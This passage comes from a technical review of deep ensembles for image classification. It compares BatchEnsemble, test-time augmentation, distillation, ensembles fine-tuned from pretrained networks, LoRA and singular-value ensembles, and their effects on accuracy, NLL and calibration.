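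The paper's theoretical reason is that BatchEnsemble's members can only rescale the rows and columns of one shared set of weights, so they can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the combinations of weights open to independent networks. But this does not prove that the members must agree, because even that small fraction may contain very different classifiers. Thuy and Benoit found that BatchEnsemble's members disagreed on unknown parts about as much as independent networks did.

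Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Thuy and Benoit tuned BatchEnsemble separately, trained it for 50% more epochs than the single network, and started its multipliers at random values of +1 or −1 to make the members differ. Their task was also much easier. The ResNet-18s trained for only 75 epochs, whereas the original BatchEnsemble work trained wider, deeper networks for 250 to 375. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* suggests that much of the originally reported gain came from those larger networks rather than from ensembling.

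Neither experiment used temperature scaling, and Thuy and Benoit did not give a single network the extra epochs. The poor BatchEnsemble scores in Laurent and colleagues' table are also weak evidence. BatchEnsemble with ResNet-50 reached 66.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 12 points below one ordinary network, which suggests that training went badly. BatchEnsemble can probably work on a small, well-tuned problem, but it isn't safe to assume that its members differ without measuring their disagreement.

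### Altered copies of the test image

Test-time augmentation uses a single ordinary network to classify several randomly cropped and flipped copies of an image, then averages the probabilities. Ashukha and colleagues found that on ImageNet this came close to an ensemble given only the central crop. The table gives the NLL of ResNet50s at the best temperature.

| Predictions per image | One network, altered copies | Deep ensemble, central crop |
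|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.938 | 0.935 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.823 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| 50 | 0.805 | 0.788 |

One network with 50 copies matches a plain ensemble of ten networks, and its error is also close, at 21.1% compared with 20.9%. With only five copies, it gains a third as much as an ensemble of five networks does.

Counting training, one network that classifies 50 copies of each image takes less computation than an ensemble of ten until it has classified about 78 million images. Training a ResNet50 takes about as much arithmetic as 346 million predictions, so training one network instead of ten saves the equivalent of about 3.1 billion predictions. The single network then makes 40 more predictions per image than the ensemble, which gradually uses up that saving. A researcher or a small clinic would classify far fewer than 78 million images, but a popular online service would soon pass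 that number.

Altered copies help less on CIFAR, where the images are too small to yield very different crops. Ten copies lowered the NLL of one ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 0.150 to 0.134, while ten independent networks reached 0.112. For one WideResNet on CIFAR-100, even 100 copies lowered the NLL only from 0.797 to 0.738.

Test-time augmentation is also a strong baseline for other methods. With 50 altered copies of each ImageNet image, variational inference had an NLL of 0.805 and the Laplace approximation 0.809, no better than an ordinary network with the same copies. A new method that averages many predictions from one network should therefore have to beat an ordinary network with test-time augmentation as well as one given a single central crop.

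### Distillation and cascades

Distillation trains one network to reproduce the averaged probabilities of an ensemble of M networks. The distilled network needs only one pass per image, but training the ensemble first brings the total to M + 1 training runs. Huang and colleagues likewise describe distillation as a way to reduce computation at test time, and snapshots as a way to reduce it during training. One could combine the two methods by distilling a set of snapshots.

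Cascades such as the one by Wang and colleagues stop early on easy images. This also saves compute only during prediction, because every network in the cascade still needs training.

### Recent claims to match deep ensembles

Two newer methods have reported results close to a deep ensemble's, but both comparisons leave out something a fair test should include. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) speeds up training by adding noise to a trained network's weights to create further members. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two kinds of noise.

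| | Undamaged images | Most heavily damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 89.7% | 53.5% |
| Uniform noise | 91.5% | 54.6% |
| Bell-shaped noise | 91.3% | 55.1% |
| Standard ensemble | 91.6% | 56.1% |

Uniform noise gives 94% of the standard ensemble's improvement on undamaged images but only about 40% on the most heavily damaged ones. The method is clearly further behind the standard ensemble in calibration than in accuracy, which the paper leaves for future work. The networks are also weak by current standards, so the result may not carry over to better ones. A single network had an error of 10.3%, which leaves far more room for improvement than the 4.7% error of Ashukha and colleagues' ResNet110s.

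The five-network ensemble that MoDEX nearly matched in *Courtroom Analogy* was also weak, and a stronger one would be harder to match. It was 92.55% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the four-member ResNet-18 ensembles of Laurent and colleagues reached 95.1%.

The ensemble has a slight lead at identifying its own mistakes, but Ashukha and colleagues argue that such scores are not comparable between classifiers. Each classifier makes different mistakes, so each score measures a different task, and a classifier that makes many obvious mistakes can score well. MoDEX's lead at recognising house numbers is easier to trust, because every classifier in that test must separate the same two groups of images.

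## Do the gains remain when networks start from pretrained weights?

Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained network and averaging their predictions still improves accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL). On tasks where researchers measured both, averaging these copies gained about half to two-thirds as much accuracy as averaging separately pretrained networks, because starting from the same weights makes the copies' predictions more alike. Averaging can also raise expected calibration error (ECE) if the individual networks are already well calibrated or underconfident. Fitting one temperature afterwards usually corrects this on ordinary images.

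### One expensive start or several

Pretraining teaches a network general visual features from a very large collection of images, with or without labels. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a particular task. The usual procedure is to replace the last layer with a new one that has random weights and an output for each class, then train the whole network briefly on the task's images.

If pretraining takes computation P and fine-tuning takes F, an ensemble of M networks can take either of two totals:

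M copies of one pretrained network = P + M × F

M separately pretrained networks = M × (P + F)

Fine-tuning (F) often takes far less computation than pretraining (P). In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) pretrained ResNet-50s without labels for 1,000 passes through ImageNet, or about 1.28 billion images. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 took 25 passes, or 1.25 million images. Fine-tuning five copies of one pretrained network instead of one adds only 0.4% to the total number of images processed, while pretraining five networks separately multiplies the total by five. For someone who downloads the pretrained network, P is zero, so fine-tuning five copies takes five times as much computation as fine-tuning one.

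Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained network saves compute but gives up the main source of diversity in an ordinary deep ensemble, the random initial weights. The copies differ only in their new last layers, the order of the training images and any random augmentation. If only the last layer is trained, they vary even less, because the cross-entropy loss is then a convex function of the trained weights and different starts lead to nearly the same classifier. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) explains that only the last layer can be trained for some medical networks, because their developers release the image features but not the weights.

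### Ensembles for tasks with few images

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, compared several sources of diversity among ensemble members on 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each. Some tasks used ordinary photographs, some used satellite or medical images, and some involved counting objects or judging distances. They used ResNet-50s pretrained on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images. For most ensembles, they fine-tuned about 60 networks per task and used held-out images to choose up to 15 of them.

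| | All 19 tasks | Ordinary photographs | Counting, distance and similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.6% | 77.8% | 57.9% |
| One pretrained network, different random seeds | 74.9% | 78.5% | 66.2% |
| One pretrained network, different training settings | 75.6% | 80.1% | 66.6% |
| Separately pretrained networks | 76.5% | 81.3% | 67.7% |
| Specialist networks | 76.4% | 82.2% | 66.8% |

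Ensembles of copies of one pretrained network gained 4.3 percentage points on average, and pretraining each network separately added another 1.6. The 4.3-point gain may overstate the effect of averaging, because the single network was trained with an earlier recipe that included mixup. On ordinary photographs, the copies gained only 0.7 points, compared with 3.5 for separately pretrained networks.

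Varying the starting point with specialists takes less compute than pretraining each network separately. Mustafa and colleagues made most of the specialists by training a general network for two more passes on one part of the JFT data, such as a particular group of animals or plants. They then picked the specialists whose features best suited each task. These ensembles did about as well as those from 15 separate pretraining runs, although their members were chosen from 244 candidates. Picking specialists at random worked less well.

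Pretraining mattered more than any of these choices. With so few images, ensembles trained from scratch could not match a single fine-tuned network. Mustafa and colleagues also fine-tuned ensembles on ImageNet and tested them on shifted versions of it. The specialists were on average 2.2 points more accurate than copies of one network trained with different settings. These comparisons measured accuracy but not NLL or calibration.

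### How much diversity a shared start loses

Sadrtdinov and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned five ResNet-50s from one pretrained network and five more, each from its own separately pretrained network, with the same design and settings. The networks with supervised pretraining came from the ImageNet collection of Ashukha and colleagues. SUN-397 contains photographs of 397 kinds of scene.

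| Task and type of pretraining | One network | Five copies of one | Five separately pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with labels | 84.47% | 85.65% | 86.82% |
| CIFAR-100, without labels | 85.96% | 87.33% | 88.10% |
| SUN-397, with labels | – | 62.23% | 64.65% |
| SUN-397, without labels | 64.32% | 65.77% | 67.04% |
| CIFAR-10, with labels | – | 97.52% | 97.69% |
| CIFAR-10, without labels | – | 97.97% | 98.14% |

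They measured diversity as

diversity = 100 × (share of images on which two networks choose different classes) / (larger of their error rates)

On CIFAR-100, networks that started from the same supervised pretrained weights had a diversity score of 60, compared with 83 for networks pretrained separately. When pretraining used no labels, the scores were 66 and 80. Starting from the same weights therefore reduced diversity by 27% with supervised pretraining and by 17% with label-free pretraining. These reductions were almost the same on damaged images.

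Accuracy did not drop noticeably along a straight line between the weights of two copies, although it usually drops between networks trained from scratch. The copies therefore lay in one region of good solutions, which the researchers call the pre-train basin.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried to push networks out of this region by training snapshot ensembles with long cycles and high learning rates. On CIFAR-100, this raised the diversity score from 66 to 81, slightly above that of separately pretrained networks. But the networks also moved away from the features that made pretraining useful, and their average individual accuracy fell from 86.0% to 82.5%. The ensemble reached only 85.6%, less than a single ordinary fine-tuned network.

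StarSSE, a milder version, worked better. It fine-tunes one network normally, then starts all the others from that network and trains each one separately, usually with a higher learning rate. On CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, it closed 39% to 81% of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of ensemble. On CIFAR-10 with supervised pretraining, however, it did slightly worse than ordinary copies. Its ensembles were also less robust to image damage than ordinary copies, because their members lost more accuracy on damaged images.

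Averaging the weights of networks in the same region can produce a single good network, called a model soup, that needs only one pass per image. On CIFAR-100 after pretraining without labels, a soup of StarSSE networks matched their ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images and exceeded it on damaged ones. However, a soup gives no measure of disagreement between networks, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues did not report its calibration.

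StarSSE also beat ordinary copies on ImageNet when all the networks started from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. The researchers left out separately pretrained CLIP models because pretraining them would have taken too much computation. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), which estimates a range of plausible probabilities from a single CLIP or SigLIP model, also describes the methods it would normally compare against as requiring too much computation at that scale.

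### Ensembling during pretraining

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) varied pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They used BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, in some of the later layers of vision transformers with up to 325 million weights, pretrained on up to 4 billion images. On ImageNet, BatchEnsemble did better on all three measures when it was present from the start of pretraining than when it was added only for fine-tuning. They found the same for ordinary deep ensembles, which agrees with the ResNet-50 results.

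This may explain why BatchEnsemble has done badly when researchers add it to a pretrained transformer. In a comparison described below, it reached 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while a single fine-tuned network reached 76.6%.

Tran and colleagues also compared ensembles with larger networks. Moving up one size, from their small transformer to the medium or from the medium to the large, takes about four times as much computation, as does going from one network to four. The single larger network tended to do better on ImageNet accuracy and on an average of many reliability measures. Wang and colleagues found the opposite among the largest EfficientNets. One likely reason for the difference is that Tran and colleagues used a much larger pretraining dataset, which leaves more for a bigger network to learn.

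### Members made of small added weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, gave each member its own correction. If W₀ is a pretrained weight matrix, member i uses

W_i = W₀ + B_i × A_i

where B_i is a tall, narrow matrix and A_i a short, wide one. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 weights instead of 589,824. Sixteen members add only 12% to the weights of a transformer with 87 million.

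The next table compares this with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. All members start from the same pretrained transformer, and the results do not include temperature scaling.

| | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL | Skin lesion accuracy | Skin lesion NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, full fine-tuning | 76.6% | 1.181 | 84.1% | 1.138 |
| One network, LoRA | 79.6% | 0.671 | 83.2% | 0.569 |
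| Sixteen networks, full fine-tuning | 79.8% | 0.745 | 85.8% | 0.536 |
| Sixteen members, LoRA | 82.5% | 0.587 | 88.0% | 0.342 |

On CIFAR-100, a single LoRA network had a better NLL than an ensemble of sixteen fully fine-tuned networks. Much of the difference was due to overconfidence. The ECE was 14.5% for one fully fine-tuned network and 10.0% for the ensemble, but 1.4% for a single LoRA network. Temperature scaling would probably shrink the gap in NLL, but not the LoRA ensemble's 2.7-point lead in accuracy.

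Mühlematter and colleagues attribute the LoRA ensemble's lead to diversity among its members. On skin lesions, the LoRA members disagreed more than the fully fine-tuned networks, which stayed closer to their pretrained weights. Extra trainable weights do not explain the lead, because one network with a rank-128 correction had nearly as many trainable weights as the whole ensemble but was only 77.0% accurate.

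With two smaller transformers on the same skin lesions, however, full ensembles were 1.1 to 1.5 points more accurate than LoRA ensembles, although the LoRA ensembles had better NLL and ECE. Mühlematter and colleagues conclude that LoRA's advantage grows with network size. But their largest network also divided images into coarser patches and was the least accurate of the three, so size may not be the cause. On iNaturalist, which covers 5,089 species, a full ensemble of four networks and a LoRA ensemble were about equally accurate (49.6% and 49.3%), but the LoRA ensemble had a much lower ECE (4.5% against 19.9%).

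LoRA saves memory but not training time. On one A100, training sixteen LoRA members together took 1,832 seconds per pass through CIFAR-100, and training sixteen full networks one after another took 1,824. Prediction with LoRA needed about a ninth of the memory and was more than five times as fast for one image at a time, although the amount of computation still grows with the number of members.

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, reduced the added weights further. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength:

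W = Σ_i σ_i × u_i × v_iᵀ

The ensemble members share the directions u_i and v_i from pretraining, and each learns its own strengths σ_i. Eight members add about 1% to the number of weights in a medium-sized transformer, not counting their separate last layers.

The experiments used four-member ensembles built on small vision transformers from the DINO family, which are pretrained on unlabeled images. Full ensembles lowered NLL on all four tasks, including from 0.65 to 0.50 on CIFAR-100. The ensembles that needed fewer resources did better still. LoRA reached 0.37 on CIFAR-100, and the new method had the lowest NLL on flowers, textures and pet breeds. The new method depends heavily on good pretraining. It was the worst method tested when training started from random weights, because the shared directions then carry no useful information.

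### When one network is already well calibrated

These experiments include several cases where a single network had little calibration error to remove. The table compares one network with an ensemble fine-tuned in the same way. The LoRA ensembles have sixteen members and the others have four.

| Fine-tuning and task | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble | NLL, one network | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
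| LoRA, CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.163 | 0.128 |
| LoRA, CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 0.671 | 0.587 |
| Strengths only, CIFAR-100 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Strengths only, flowers | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Strengths only, pet breeds | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Full, pet breeds | 8.6% | 13.3% | 0.61 | 0.43 |

NLL improved in all six cases, but ECE rose in four. The improvement in NLL is unlikely to come from a better temperature, because most of these single networks were already nearly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, accuracy also rose by about three percentage points.

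The last row shows that ECE can mislead by itself, because it counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike. The single network was 81.4% accurate, and its ECE implies an average confidence of at most 90.0%. Averaging the networks' predictions cannot raise that figure. The ensemble was 89.2% accurate, so its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by at most 0.8 points. At least 6.2 points of its 13.3% ECE must therefore come from underconfidence. Turkoglu and colleagues trained for only about 200 steps, which may have contributed. Mühlematter and colleagues also found their CIFAR-100 ensemble underconfident, and fitting a single temperature afterwards made its calibration nearly perfect.

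Many recent ImageNet classifiers are underconfident before any averaging. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this in ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three accurate designs that benefit from extensive pretraining. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%. If all of that error is underconfidence, its average confidence was 76.8%. An ensemble of such networks with 87.2% accuracy would then have an ECE of at least 10.4%. Temperature scaling lowered the single network's ECE to 1.6%, which would leave an ensemble almost no room to improve it.

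Not every large pretrained network starts out so underconfident. Tran and colleagues' transformers had an average ECE below 2.5% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and Plex roughly halved it. On shifted images, Plex lowered ECE by about three percentage points. But Plex also has a last layer that models noise in the labels, so BatchEnsemble may account for only part of these gains.

A temperature fitted on ordinary images can worsen calibration on damaged ones. The newer designs are underconfident on ordinary images, so the fitted temperature raises their confidence. Damage makes networks more confident relative to their accuracy, which partly cancels this underconfidence, and the same temperature can then raise confidence too far. On the two strongest levels of damage, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. Hekler and colleagues did not test ensembles.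 Averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence where they disagree, so it might offset some of this harm, but copies of one pretrained network may disagree too little to do so.
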